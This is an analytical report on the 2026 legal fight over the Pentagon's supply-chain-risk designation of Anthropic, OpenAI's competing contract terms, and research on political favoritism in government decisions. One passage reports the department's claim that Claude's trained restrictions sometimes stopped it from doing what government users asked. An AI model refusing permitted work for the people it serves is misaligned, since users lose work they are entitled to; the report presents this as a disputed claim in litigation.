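Anthropic also argued that the government had denied it due process, which generally means notice and a chance to respond before the government takes away something the law protects. Under the "stigma-plus" rule, a company that claims this right because the government damaged its reputation must show that the government also took away some legal right or benefit. Lin found both, because the designation labeled Anthropic an adversary and the measures together took away its right to compete for federal work.

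She relied heavily on a decision that the appeals court in Washington had issued nine days earlier. It concerned Hesai, a company the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company." In such cases, the government has to notify the company, disclose the unclassified evidence and let it respond in writing before its decision takes effect, unless there is a specific need for haste. For example, the government can freeze a suspected terrorist group's money without warning, because a warning would give the group time to move it.

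Lin found no comparable emergency. The department's remaining concern was about future versions of Claude, and the department controlled when those would be installed. Yet Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued. The government pointed out that § 3252 allows it to limit disclosure, but this was a weak justification because it had filed its entire record on the court's public docket.

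Given a chance to respond, the company could have quickly explained that it has no access to an installed model, which would have ruled out the main danger in Michael's memorandum. This might not have changed Hegseth's mind. The government's lawyers told the court there was "no doubt about the Secretary's commitment to his course of action." They meant that the procedural mistakes had made no difference, but their statement also suggests that his decision did not depend on the evidence.

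The dates also suggest that the official reasons were a pretext, which is one ground on which federal courts can set aside an agency's decision as "arbitrary and capricious." Hegseth ordered the designation on a Friday, Michael's memorandum is dated the following Monday, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on Tuesday. By contrast, in a Supreme Court case that the government cited in its defense, the agency had taken six weeks to reconsider a decision its leaders already favored.

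Only one document offered in support of the designation predated the announcement: a vendor's preliminary report dated February 26, two days after Hegseth's ultimatum. Lin found no evidence in it of the supposed risks. Michael wrote the risk assessment, although the department's regulations assign that task to the under secretary for intelligence. Hegseth also sent congressional committees six identical notices, none of which included the legally required discussion of less drastic measures.

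Anthropic lost one claim, that the president had no power to order every agency to stop using the company's products. Lin held that Anthropic had not shown this, but she still blocked the agencies from carrying out his order because it was retaliatory and because they had acted without due process.

### The opposite finding in Washington

The case in Washington concerned only the exclusion under the newer statute, § 4713. On April 8, three judges refused Anthropic's request to suspend the exclusion while they reviewed it, but agreed to hear the case quickly. In a four-page order, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

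In the order, the judges also described the company's refusal as "the impetus for the determination," according to the text published in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). This was background in a preliminary order written before full briefing, so it did not decide the question of motive. It does show how the judges understood the dispute at that stage. One of them, Karen LeCraft Henderson, later sided with Anthropic.

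At the D.C. Circuit hearing on May 19, Judges Katsas and Rao, both Trump appointees, doubted that the court could second-guess Hegseth. Bloomberg Government reported that they also suggested the unpredictability of AI and the government's lack of trust in the supplier might be enough to justify the exclusion. The court then asked both sides for more briefs. The docket shows that Anthropic reported on June 4 that it had received the government's decision on whether to reconsider the exclusion. Later that month the court combined the case with a second petition from the company.

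On September 25 the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the opinion, and Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces its passage on speech. He and Rao agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion seriously harmed the company, but they could "discern no causal connection between the two."

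The majority, too, relied on the timeline. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the department still offered it a large contract in 2025. In January 2026 Amodei published his essay on the dangers of AI in democracies, and the department kept negotiating. It acted only when the company finally refused. The majority thought that rhetoric like Hegseth's post is seldom a good guide to whether an executive action is lawful, and that the post was in substance about the contract. In it, he had demanded access for every lawful purpose and called Anthropic's behavior a case of "how not to do business."

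The D.C. Circuit majority also took the department's practical worries more seriously than Lin had. It gave weight to Anthropic's practice of training restrictions into Claude, because these restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A disagreement about Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the department unsure whether the model would work as needed. Lin had considered the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the question about a military operation, and found that neither gave much support to the department's worries.

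On due process, the majority held that the department had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and its reasons, then given it a fair opportunity to contest them. Section 4713 lets an agency delay notice in urgent cases. Anthropic had pointed out that the department was requiring it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while barring other contractors from using it. That does not look like an emergency, although replacing software that soldiers depend on takes time.

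### How the statutes affected the question of motive

Much of the disagreement comes from the wording of the two laws. Anthropic argued that § 4713, like the older statute, is aimed at hostile governments and other bad actors. CCIA explains that the majority disagreed, based on the ordinary meanings of the verbs in the definition. To "manipulate" a product can mean to control it skillfully, and to "deny" can mean to decline to allow something. The majority therefore considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it."

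Henderson dissented on this point. She thought Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who subvert systems through deception. She wrote that, under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a limit the department considers unreasonable. She would have ruled for Anthropic on the statute, so she did not decide the speech question.

If openly enforcing a usage limit can make a company a supply chain risk, the refusal is a sufficient legal reason to exclude it, and a court does not need to look for another. Lin was applying a narrower statute, § 3252, which requires an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system. A refusal to sign is not enough under that law, so the government had to explain why an openly stubborn supplier might become a secret saboteur. It relied on the company's public hostility, and that argument did the most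 damage to the government's case.

The judges also considered different speech. The majority asked mainly whether officials had punished Anthropic for its general support of AI safety and regulation. The timeline is good evidence against that theory, since officials had tolerated this advocacy for years. Lin asked whether they had punished Anthropic for publicly criticizing the department during the dispute. The earlier tolerance is much weaker evidence on that question, because officials who tolerate essays about AI policy may react differently to a supplier that embarrasses them during a negotiation.

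The strongest evidence for the majority's view is probably the ultimatum of February 24, when Hegseth said that refusing the clause would mean a designation and exclusion from other agencies. Amodei published his refusal on February 26, and Hegseth then did roughly what he had threatened, so Amodei's statement cannot have given him the idea. But the ultimatum came after weeks of press coverage, and earlier criticism may have persuaded Hegseth to threaten so much over a contract term that Anthropic had been refusing since the fall.

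The two rulings are partly compatible. The appeals court was not reviewing the president's order to every agency or Hegseth's ban on contractors, which are the measures a contract dispute explains least well. The department may have wanted Claude out of its own systems because of the refusal, and officials may have gone so much further because of the public criticism. This seems the most plausible account, although neither court adopted it. The rulings still conflict over the March 3 designation, where the two courts considered largely the same reasoning and disagreed about the motive.

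The majority also thought judges owe the department more deference on national security. Lin accepted that principle but held that it does not extend to deciding what the First Amendment protects. Thayer, who supported the government, agreed with her that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review," but thought she had given too little weight to the uncertainty that Anthropic's restrictions created for the military.

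### Criticism, party politics and donations

Lin distinguished Anthropic's speech from its contract terms, but she did not separate the company's criticism from its politics or determine whether donations to the president would have helped. She described the leaked memo in which Amodei blamed the punishment partly on a lack of donations and praise, but only because the government tried to use the memo against the company. Nothing suggested that officials had seen it before the designation, and she made no finding on whether Amodei's explanation was right.

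She also did not decide Anthropic's separate claim that the government had discriminated against its viewpoint, since her finding of retaliation made that unnecessary. Deciding it would have come closer to showing whether a company with opinions the government liked better could have said equally harsh things without being punished.

The president's phrase "radical left" has several possible explanations. He may have objected to what Anthropic said about surveillance and weapons, to its former Biden officials, or to its support for regulation. He may also have been using a stock insult for anyone who defied him. It was enough for Lin that the language showed hostility toward the company's rhetoric and ideology.

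Lin's findings do not show how the administration would have treated a major donor to the president that refused the same clause and gave the same interviews. They are equally consistent with the administration punishing that company just as severely for defying the Pentagon in public and with it privately negotiating a compromise. The appeals court's ruling does not settle the question either. Even if the refusal was the whole reason for the exclusion, the majority did not have to decide whether the department would have considered a friendlier company's refusal as dangerous.

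### The legal position in December 2026

Lin voided the § 3252 designation and Hegseth's ban on contractors, and permanently barred the agencies in the case from carrying out the president's order. She refused to delay her ruling by even seven days, noting that the government had been under her temporary order for more than five months without identifying any harm. The government had appealed that order to the Ninth Circuit, but both sides had agreed to pause the appeal until the court in Washington ruled.

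Her decision leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. A developer that wins a retaliation case regains the right to compete for government work, but the government can still stop buying from it.

The exclusion under § 4713 remains in force, so the department can keep Anthropic out of its contracts and subcontracts. On October 13 the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive. The company also says that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required and that the decision conflicts with Lin's. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's broader warning that American businesses now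 risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

The petition was still pending in late November. Morse based his prediction of a rehearing on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and the full court could rehear this one and still uphold the exclusion. It could also rule for Anthropic on Henderson's reading of the statute without addressing motive.

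Until then, a developer that sells to the Pentagon has to plan for the majority's reading. It can criticize the department in public, since all three judges who reached the question agreed that the First Amendment protects this. But if it insists on a usage limit that the department considers unreasonable, the department can treat it as a supply chain risk without showing that the developer meant any harm.

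## Whether companies on better terms with the government are treated better

OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, reached on the evening of February 27, 2026, is the closest thing to a test of whether a company the administration liked better could have kept the limits Anthropic refused to give up. Neither court had to decide that question. OpenAI was on better terms with the White House, partly because of donations by OpenAI's president. The company said it had the same two red lines as Anthropic and a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring.

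The next day the company published the main clauses in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), and on March 2 it added two more that it had since negotiated. The rest of the contract is not public. The main sources for Anthropic's demands are Amodei's statements, the litigation and press accounts of the talks.

| Subject | What Anthropic wanted | OpenAI's clauses, February 28 | OpenAI's changes, March 2 |
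|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Most uses, minus the two red lines | "All lawful purposes" | None |
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons until models are reliable enough | No independent direction of weapons where law or department policy requires human control | None |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even if legal | Compliance with existing law; no "unconstrained monitoring" of private information | No intentional domestic surveillance |
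| Commercial data on Americans | No bulk collection or analysis | No mention | No use for deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring |
| Intelligence agencies | Use by the National Security Agency (NSA) on some classified material | No exclusion | No use without a new agreement |

### The agreement clause by clause

OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic had rejected. The other clauses in OpenAI's agreement narrow that permission, but mostly by citing rules the Pentagon already had to follow.

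OpenAI's contract says its system may not "independently direct autonomous weapons," but only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The main rule is a Pentagon directive that calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment," according to The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*. That is looser than requiring a person to approve each strike. Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team until June 2025, thought the word "direct" would also let OpenAI's models form part of an autonomous weapon as long as they did not make the final decision.

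OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to today's rules even if the government later changes them. The published wording only partly supports this. It cites the directive by its date, January 25, 2023, only in a sentence requiring the Pentagon to test autonomous systems before using them. The sentence about human control refers to department policy in general, which the department can rewrite. In *A Tale of Three Contracts* (2026), the blogger thezvi reported that almost all the legal opinions he had seen rejected OpenAI's claim.

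OpenAI relied more on how it would deliver the model. The Pentagon would use it only through the cloud, and OpenAI argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. This is a real restriction that no existing law imposes, but Anthropic had considered the same arrangement during its talks and rejected it. The Decoder, citing *The Atlantic*, explains that a drone can take instructions over a network from a distant data center, and that the Pentagon is trying to move computing power closer to the battlefield. If the model is making the battlefield decisions, where it runs makes little ethical difference.

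The original surveillance clause did even less. The Pentagon agreed to handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, and with several intelligence laws, all of which it already had to obey. It also agreed not to carry out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which leaves room for monitoring with some constraint. The clause did not address the purchases of commercial data that worried Amodei.

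Critics attacked the deal immediately. Axios reported on March 3 that Altman said he had been trying to calm the situation, but that the result "looked opportunistic and sloppy." *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI was reopening its "rushed" agreement to add explicit prohibitions on domestic surveillance. Under the new clauses, the Pentagon may not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The department "understands" this to prohibit deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with commercially acquired personal information. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had promised not to let its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, use the service, but the published clauses do not include that promise.

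### The phrase about bulk data

The March 2 amendment addresses much the same issue over which Anthropic's talks had failed three days earlier. According to press accounts summarized by The Decoder, Anthropic learned on the morning of February 27 that Hegseth's team would remove phrases such as "as appropriate" from the Pentagon's commitments. Anthropic's lawyers had thought these phrases would let the Pentagon avoid its commitments. In one draft, the Pentagon would keep the ability to override or disable the AI system "as appropriate." As thezvi pointed out, the department could then decide that an override was not appropriate, which would make the commitment meaningless.

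By the afternoon, the main obstacle was the commercial data on Americans that Michael wanted permission to analyze. According to *The Atlantic*, it included location and browsing records, chatbot queries, Google searches and credit card transactions, which a model could cross-reference. The government had a reason to want this data, since official task forces have warned for decades that American intelligence will fall behind if it ignores openly available data about adversaries, according to The Spokesman-Review.

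Anthropic offered to let the NSA use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the law that governs much of the agency's eavesdropping. In return, it wanted a binding guarantee that commercial data on Americans would be off-limits. The Pentagon refused. According to Amodei, it wanted Anthropic to delete its phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data."

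OpenAI's amended contract also mentions commercial data, but with a different verb. In an analysis quoted by thezvi, Brad Carson, a former congressman and Army general counsel, explained why this might matter by imagining how an unscrupulous Pentagon lawyer would read the clause. The clause cites FISA, where "surveillance" is a technical term that roughly means intercepting communications. Running purchased records through a model doesn't intercept communications, so the lawyer could call it data analysis. "Tracking" and "monitoring" are harder to get around, but both suggest following someone over time. The lawyer could argue that neither word covers a single query, such as who in Tulsa visited a mosque and booked a trip to New York.

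If the lawyer Carson imagines is right, OpenAI's clause permits what Anthropic's phrase would have ruled out. Carson is not neutral, since he helped found Public First, which Anthropic has funded. But he called the amendment an improvement, provided the Pentagon follows it in good faith, because current law lets intelligence agencies search such databases freely.

### A favored company or a more flexible one

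One reading is that the Pentagon accepted an objection from a company it liked after punishing a company it disliked for the same objection. Earlier that week, Altman had said publicly that OpenAI would also refuse to let its models be used in autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon still negotiated with him. *The New York Times*' sources said that Michael came to favor Altman, who had been courting the administration, while publicly calling Amodei a "liar" with a "God-complex." Hegseth shared Altman's announcement of the deal.

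The Pentagon also gave OpenAI a kind of control that it said it feared Anthropic having. Michael's risk memorandum had warned that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during an operation. OpenAI runs its model from its own cloud, updates the filters that check how people use it, and keeps "full discretion" over its safety measures. It also has engineers with security clearances working with the government. A supplier in that position could interrupt a military task much more easily than one whose model is installed on the customer's system.

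OpenAI presented these safeguards as better than those of other labs, which it said relied mainly on usage policies. Accounts of Anthropic's own safeguards conflict. The California court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its policy. But thezvi, relying partly on private sources, wrote that the military version of Claude came with filters, trained refusals and Anthropic engineers who could monitor queries. Fortune (2026) also reported that Anthropic had built its two limits into its models. If those accounts are right, the two companies had similar control, but the Pentagon treated only Anthropic as a danger.

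The other reading is that OpenAI accepted terms Anthropic had turned down. thezvi concluded that OpenAI's February 27 contract contained much or all of the language Anthropic had rejected. Altman called Michael on February 25, the day after Hegseth's ultimatum, and they had a rough framework within a day. OpenAI agreed to the general permission, then negotiated technical safeguards within it. Altman said his company wanted only to use its expertise to design a safe system, not to have a say over particular lawful military actions.

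That approach gave Michael what he had been asking Anthropic for. In January he told Amodei that the company's guardrails were "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles," according to emails reported by The Next Web (2026). For a customer worried mainly about who has the final say, OpenAI's concession set it apart from Anthropic, regardless of their politics.

The original agreement fits this second reading better. It added few limits to those already in law, and a disliked company could probably have signed it too. The amendment is harder to explain, because the Pentagon gave OpenAI a promise about commercial data soon after refusing to give Anthropic one. Favoritism would explain it, but so would several other things. The promise may be as weak as Carson feared. The Pentagon also gave up less if OpenAI was right that the contract excluded the NSA and similar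 agencies, which would have the most use for such data. Anthropic, by contrast, had offered to serve the NSA. And after cutting off Anthropic, the department needed OpenAI more than it had a few days earlier.

Shoker suggested that the Pentagon had forced a confrontation partly as a show of strength, because giving in to Anthropic would have set a precedent. After making an example of one company, it could more comfortably concede something to the next.

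OpenAI said it had asked the government to offer the same terms to every AI lab and to try to settle with Anthropic. Whether the Pentagon did so would be a good test of fair treatment. Michael's March 4 draft for Amodei came two days after OpenAI's amendment. If the draft offered Anthropic the same clause, the department had by then begun to treat the two companies' objections alike, at least in the terms it proposed, even as it was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk.

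The comparison is weaker evidence about the punishment. OpenAI never let a deadline pass without agreeing, so nobody knows whether Hegseth would have designated the company if it had.

Google and xAI add little to the comparison. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported the day before the deadline that Google, xAI and OpenAI already supplied the military's new internal network, leaving Anthropic as the only one of the four that did not. thezvi wrote that xAI had signed a contract for classified systems but that its models were not ready. Google and xAI presumably faced the January memorandum's demand for "any lawful use" wording, but neither account gives the text of their contracts, so we can't tell whether they accepted the demand outright or obtained exceptions.

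### Donors and tariff exemptions

With only two companies to compare, it is very hard to separate political favor from bargaining skill or product differences. Economists have looked for favoritism in settings where officials make thousands of similar decisions.

The closest study to this question is about tariffs. Starting in 2018, the first Trump administration taxed most imports from China and let companies apply for exemptions, one product at a time. The Office of the US Trade Representative decided each application. It had published criteria, such as whether the tariff would seriously harm American interests and whether the company could buy a substitute outside China. *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined 7,015 applications from publicly traded companies. The office approved 1,022 of them, or 14.6%.

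They compared these decisions with each company's campaign contributions through its political action committee, which collects donations from employees and passes them to candidates. To reduce the chance that companies had donated to get exemptions, they used contributions from the 2016 election cycle, before the tariffs existed. They measured contributions relative to each company's size and controlled for its industry and finances.

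Companies that gave one standard deviation more to Republicans (a common measure of how much companies differ) had a 3.94-percentage-point higher chance of approval, while those that gave one standard deviation more to Democrats had a 3.40-point lower chance. The sums were small. According to BNN Bloomberg (2024), Fotak said that $35,000 in Republican donations improved a company's odds from roughly one in seven to one in five.

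Fotak and colleagues concluded that officials were rewarding supporters and punishing opponents, because access alone would not easily explain their results. Donors get meetings and can explain their problems to officials, which could account for a benefit from giving to Republicans but not easily for harm from giving to Democrats.

Companies do not choose their donations at random, so Republican donors might have had better applications. To test several versions of this explanation, the researchers left out strongly Republican states and the industries that give most to Republicans, and controlled for how many people each company employed. They also looked at cases where several companies had applied for the same product and received different answers, which comes close to testing fair treatment because only the applicant differs. The results for contributions held up in every check. The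 apparent benefit of lobbying, 2.15 points in the main analysis, lost statistical significance in several of them.

Much besides politics influenced the decisions. Applications that met the official criteria did better, and most applications from Republican donors still failed. The researchers estimated that without political spending the office would have approved about 928 applications instead of 1,022. That difference is a net figure, since some companies lost an exemption because of whom they had supported.

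Two of the study's smaller findings are relevant to AI companies. Companies were more likely to get exemptions if they hired lobbyists who had worked for the Trump administration or later did. Companies that donated to Trump's first inauguration were not more likely to get them, which is weak evidence against the view that Altman's inaugural gift bought something. The study left out super PACs, so it doesn't show whether a $25 million gift to one would have any effect.

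Fotak and his colleagues also examined exemptions from the administration's steel and aluminum tariffs, where political spending made no difference. The Commerce Department handled those applications and posted them for public comment, and an inspector general monitored the process. The researchers attribute the contrast to this oversight. They may be right, but the department also approved almost 89% of the 14,671 requests they studied, which left officials much less opportunity to favor particular companies.

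Weaker evidence suggests that the pattern has continued in Trump's second term. OPB's *Trump grants tariff breaks to ‘politically connected’ companies, Senate Democrats say* (2026) reports that two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Chris Van Hollen, complained in early 2026 of a "closed-door" process that seemed to give tariff relief largely to companies with political connections. The senators are political opponents of Trump, and their accusation did not come with an analysis like Fotak's.

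### Pollution fines and government contracts

An exemption is a favor, but Anthropic's complaint was about a penalty. In *Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement*, Heitz, Wang and Wang (2021) studied penalties under the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution. Because political donors differ from other companies, they compared companies that had backed winners and losers in congressional elections decided by less than five percentage points. Luck plays a large part in such close races, so the two groups should otherwise be similar.

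The data covered 1980 to 2010 and contained 4,805 observations, each for one company in one year. Companies that had backed more winning candidates emitted about as much pollution as the others, and the Environmental Protection Agency investigated them just as often, but they received fewer penalties and paid less. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of winners a company had backed was associated with about 4.4% lower penalties the following year. The benefit was larger when the politician had more influence over the agency, for instance through a relevant committee, and when the company mattered more to the politician.

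So connections had no visible effect on whether officials looked into a company, only on what happened once they had found something. This is similar to what we would expect if standing decides how severely a government responds to a refusal. However, a 4.4% discount is probably too small to explain the difference between a canceled contract and a government-wide ban.

The main work on procurement is *Political Influence and the Renegotiation of Government Contracts* (2021), by Brogaard, Denes and Duchin. To isolate the effect of connections, they used the sudden deaths and resignations of local politicians, which cut a company's connections for reasons unrelated to its business. They found that connected companies bid low to win a contract and then renegotiated it for better payments, deadlines and incentives.

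An earlier draft, *Political Influence and Government Investment* (2016), used close elections instead, covering 931 companies and 82,771 federal contracts between 2001 and 2010. Supporting one more narrow winner than narrow loser made a company 2.0% more likely to receive a contract, and its contracts were $11.7 million larger on average. The company was also 1.9% more likely to get more money after signing, 2.7% more likely to get a later deadline, and 2.1% more likely to have a contract with weaker monitoring.

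OpenAI's agreement followed a similar sequence: the company signed quickly and improved its terms within three days. Public criticism is enough to explain that change, and OpenAI was asking for tighter limits on its customer, not more money. Still, the research suggests that the first version of a contract may be a poor guide to how well the government treats a company. If officials are more willing to reopen contracts for companies they favor, a favored company could end up with different terms from a disliked one that signed the same contract.

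### Studies of praise and ideology

The leaked memo blamed a lack of praise as well as a lack of donations. In *Disclosing to Politicians*, Gallemore, Hoopes and colleagues (2025) tested whether companies that praise politicians are treated better. They had a language model read transcripts of public companies' earnings calls with investors and rate, from 1 to 5, how far each discussion of tariffs catered to the politicians behind them. Companies with higher ratings were more likely to receive tariff exemptions in Trump's first term, even after the researchers accounted for donations, lobbying and the chief executive's politics. The researchers found no reliable link between the ratings and winning government contracts. They do not claim that the flattery caused the exemptions, and a model's ratings of something so subtle are bound to be noisy.

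Two other results suggest that politics matters less in buying technology than in granting exemptions. *Ideological Customer Capital* (Dou, Ji and colleagues, 2026) models how federal agencies choose among bidders. In office management, a company whose political alignment with the agency was one standard deviation lower earned about 9% less from contracts. In transportation, the less aligned company earned about 19% more, which simple favoritism would not predict. In information technology, the industry closest to AI, political alignment had a much smaller effect than a company's carbon emissions or the number of women in its leadership.

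Defense may be different. In *The Lion's Share*, Ağca and Igan found that, during an unexpected surge in US defense spending, companies that lobbied received about a third more in defense contracts than those that did not. They warn that their data cannot show cause and effect. Big contractors have more reason to lobby and more capacity to take on new work, so influence probably doesn't explain all of the difference.

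An international study, *Political Connections and Government Contracting*, found that companies raised the value of their defense contracts by around 40% by hiring managers who had served in the purchasing country's military, and by 88% if those managers were high-ranking veterans. A retired general knows people in the ministry but also knows what the army needs, so part of the effect may come from expertise. Connections of this kind also have little to do with supporting the party in power, and having Patrick Shanahan as an adviser did not protect Anthropic.

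Brogaard's and Dou's studies probably miss the contracts most relevant to the dispute. Both use a federal database that excludes classified contracts, and the Pentagon's most sensitive uses of AI are classified.

### Democratic administrations and other countries

No comparable study shows whether a Democratic administration has punished Republican donors. Fotak and his colleagues wrote in a research brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that they were only then obtaining data on the relatively few exemptions the Biden administration had processed. They said that their findings concern one administration, and that the same system would let another administration do what that one did.

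Some indirect evidence comes from the 2009 stimulus, passed under Barack Obama, which gave officials a great deal of money to spend with little oversight. Brogaard and colleagues found that companies with more connections to politicians who had narrowly won election were 3.8% more likely to receive stimulus contracts, nearly double their figure for contracts in general. But they counted connections to politicians of both parties, so the finding shows that connections helped companies under a Democratic president, not that companies connected to Democrats were favored.

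Goldman, Rocholl and So studied companies with former politicians on their boards around the 1994 election, when Republicans took control of Congress. Fotak and colleagues report that companies connected to the winning party gained an average of $270 million in contracts, while those connected to the losing party fell $77 million behind other companies. Bill Clinton, a Democrat, remained president, so Congress must have had some influence over who received contracts.

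Heitz and colleagues found lower pollution penalties for companies connected to winning Republicans and no statistically significant effect for those connected to winning Democrats. They thought this fit the Republicans' traditional preference for lighter enforcement. For total fines, however, the estimated reduction is slightly larger for Democratic connections than for Republican ones, though less precise, so the data do not rule out that companies connected to Democrats also benefited.

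Favoritism in contracting is easy to find outside the United States. In South Korea, a newly elected president put members of his personal networks in charge of state-owned companies, which then gave contracts to businesses in the same networks. According to Fotak and colleagues' summary, Schoenherr (2019) found that the yearly public contracts of connected private companies rose by an amount equal to 3% of their assets. *Growth by Intervention* (2026) classifies none of Hungary's ten largest construction companies in 2008 as politically connected. By 2024 six of them were, after the government had favored domestic contractors for infrastructure for more than a decade.

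The Korean and Hungarian cases show that very different kinds of governments reward companies on good terms with them. Neither case shows how officials there would respond if such a company refused them something.

### From favors to safety objections

Most of this research concerns companies that wanted something the government could easily give. An exemption for one importer costs the Treasury a little revenue and doesn't reduce the president's power. Anthropic wanted the Pentagon to give up discretion over how it used a weapon or a database. Officials might well refuse that even to a close ally. If the ally insisted in public, they might see it as disloyal and could react more harshly than they would to opposition from a company they already disliked. The studies don't address that possibility because a company applying for an exemption isn't defying the government.

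The studies also mostly cover routine decisions by officials who handled many cases. Researchers can detect a small bias across thousands of applications, even if it decided only a few of them. The president and the secretary of war made the decision about Anthropic themselves, after weeks of publicity. Personal dislike could have influenced them much more than it would influence officials in a tariff office, or the stakes could have made them concentrate on the contract. We can't determine which from average effects in routine cases.

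The finding about discretion probably transfers best to AI companies. Political connections mattered when officials could choose among applicants with little outside scrutiny or decide how heavily to fine a polluter, but not in the steel and aluminum process, which was more open. The Pentagon had wide discretion over Anthropic and used a procedure that let it act before the company could reply. Favoritism could easily have affected the outcome under those conditions, which is a reason for suspicion but not proof that it did.

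### The JEDI contract

The Pentagon had faced a similar suspicion before. In October 2019 it awarded Microsoft the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract, worth up to $10 billion over ten years, which many people had expected Amazon to win. Trump had attacked Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, for years over coverage in *The Washington Post*, which Bezos owns. That summer Trump had also said publicly that he was looking into the contract after hearing complaints. Amazon sued, alleging that the president had pressed the Pentagon to choose another company.

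The Defense Department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, investigated and reported in April 2020. The evidence he obtained indicated that nobody senior had pressured the staff who evaluated the bids and chose Microsoft. But he could not establish the full extent of the contacts between the White House and top Pentagon officials, because the White House claimed that its communications were privileged and the department's lawyers told witnesses not to answer questions about them.

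The JEDI case shows that political motives are hard to establish, even for an investigator with access to the Pentagon's staff and files. A president can influence a purchase without speaking to the people who score the bids, by shaping the requirements or replacing the officials above them. Interviews could therefore clear the evaluators without settling whether the president had influenced the purchase. Amazon had not raised a safety objection, so the case is not evidence of how the Pentagon treats one.

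The Pentagon canceled JEDI in July 2021, under Joe Biden, and later divided its replacement among four companies, including Amazon. The cancellation ended the lawsuit before any court had ruled on whether Trump influenced the award.

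## Whether political distance makes a warning more believable

An importer who asks for a tariff exemption is asking for a favor. A developer that warns officials about a danger also needs them to believe the warning. Political ties that make officials more willing to grant a favor may not make them more willing to believe a warning. An official might do favors for a loyal donor without trusting the donor's judgment about AI.

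### The false-alarm rate

Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is too dangerous for some task, and the company that makes the model warns her not to use it. If the danger were real, the company would give this warning 90% of the time. How far she should change her mind depends on the company's false-alarm rate, which is how often it would give the same warning if there were no danger.

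Suppose the company's false-alarm rate is 60%. Out of 100 similar cases, the danger is real in 20, and the company warns about 18 of them. It also warns about 48 of the 80 cases where there is no danger. Only 18 of its 66 warnings are right, so a warning raises the official's estimate of the chance of danger from 20% to about 27%. If the false-alarm rate is 10%, the company gives 8 false warnings alongside the 18 true ones, and a warning raises her estimate to about 69%.

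The company is equally good at spotting real danger in both cases. The view that political standing makes a warning more believable and the view that independence does are both claims about how the official estimates the false-alarm rate. She may estimate a low rate for an ally because it rarely objects, and for an independent firm because objecting loses it money or favor. She will estimate a high rate for a known opponent.

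An ally's reluctance has a drawback, because the ally will also keep quiet about some real dangers. Suppose it warns about only 30% of them but almost never raises a false alarm:

| Source of the warning | Warns if danger is real | Warns if there is none | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual objector | 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |
| Careful independent firm | 90% | 10% | 69% | 3% |
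| Reluctant ally | 30% | 2% | 79% | 15% |

Officials should take a safety warning most seriously when it comes from a developer allied with the administration. But an allied developer will not mention most of the real dangers, so its silence should do little to reassure them. An administration that listened only to its allies would receive few warnings, although those warnings would be very convincing.

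These percentages are only illustrations, and officials rarely have the data to work out real ones. There are few serious warnings about AI models, and it is often unclear afterwards whether they were right. If officials take precautions after a warning and nothing happens, the warning can look like a false alarm even if the precautions prevented a disaster. So officials mostly have to guess the rate from what they think of the company's motives, and politics can easily influence that guess. The result also depends on how likely an official thought the danger was before the warning. An official who began at 5% would reach only about 32% after a warning from the careful independent firm.

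### Exaggeration and costly refusals

Many warnings require no sacrifice from the person making them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when an expert makes such statements to a decision-maker who wants something slightly different, the expert can credibly report only a range in which the truth lies.

In a simple case of their model, the danger lies between 0 and 100, with every level equally likely. Officials want precautions that match the danger exactly, and the company wants them 10 points stricter. If officials believed the company's exact numbers, it would add 10 to each, so they can't rely on them. But they can believe it when it says only whether the danger is above or below 30. When it says "below," they set precautions at 15, the middle of that range, and when it says "above," they choose 65. A company that knows the danger is 25 would like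 precautions of 35. That is closer to 15 than to 65, so it has no reason to lie. If the company wanted precautions 25 or more points stricter than officials did, they would learn nothing from what it said.

A warning that the speaker risks nothing by giving is more believable when the speaker and listener want similar things, which supports the view that political standing matters. But they have to want similar things about the danger in question. A developer can donate to the president and still play down a model's faults to make a sale, and one that wants regulation may exaggerate them whichever party it prefers.

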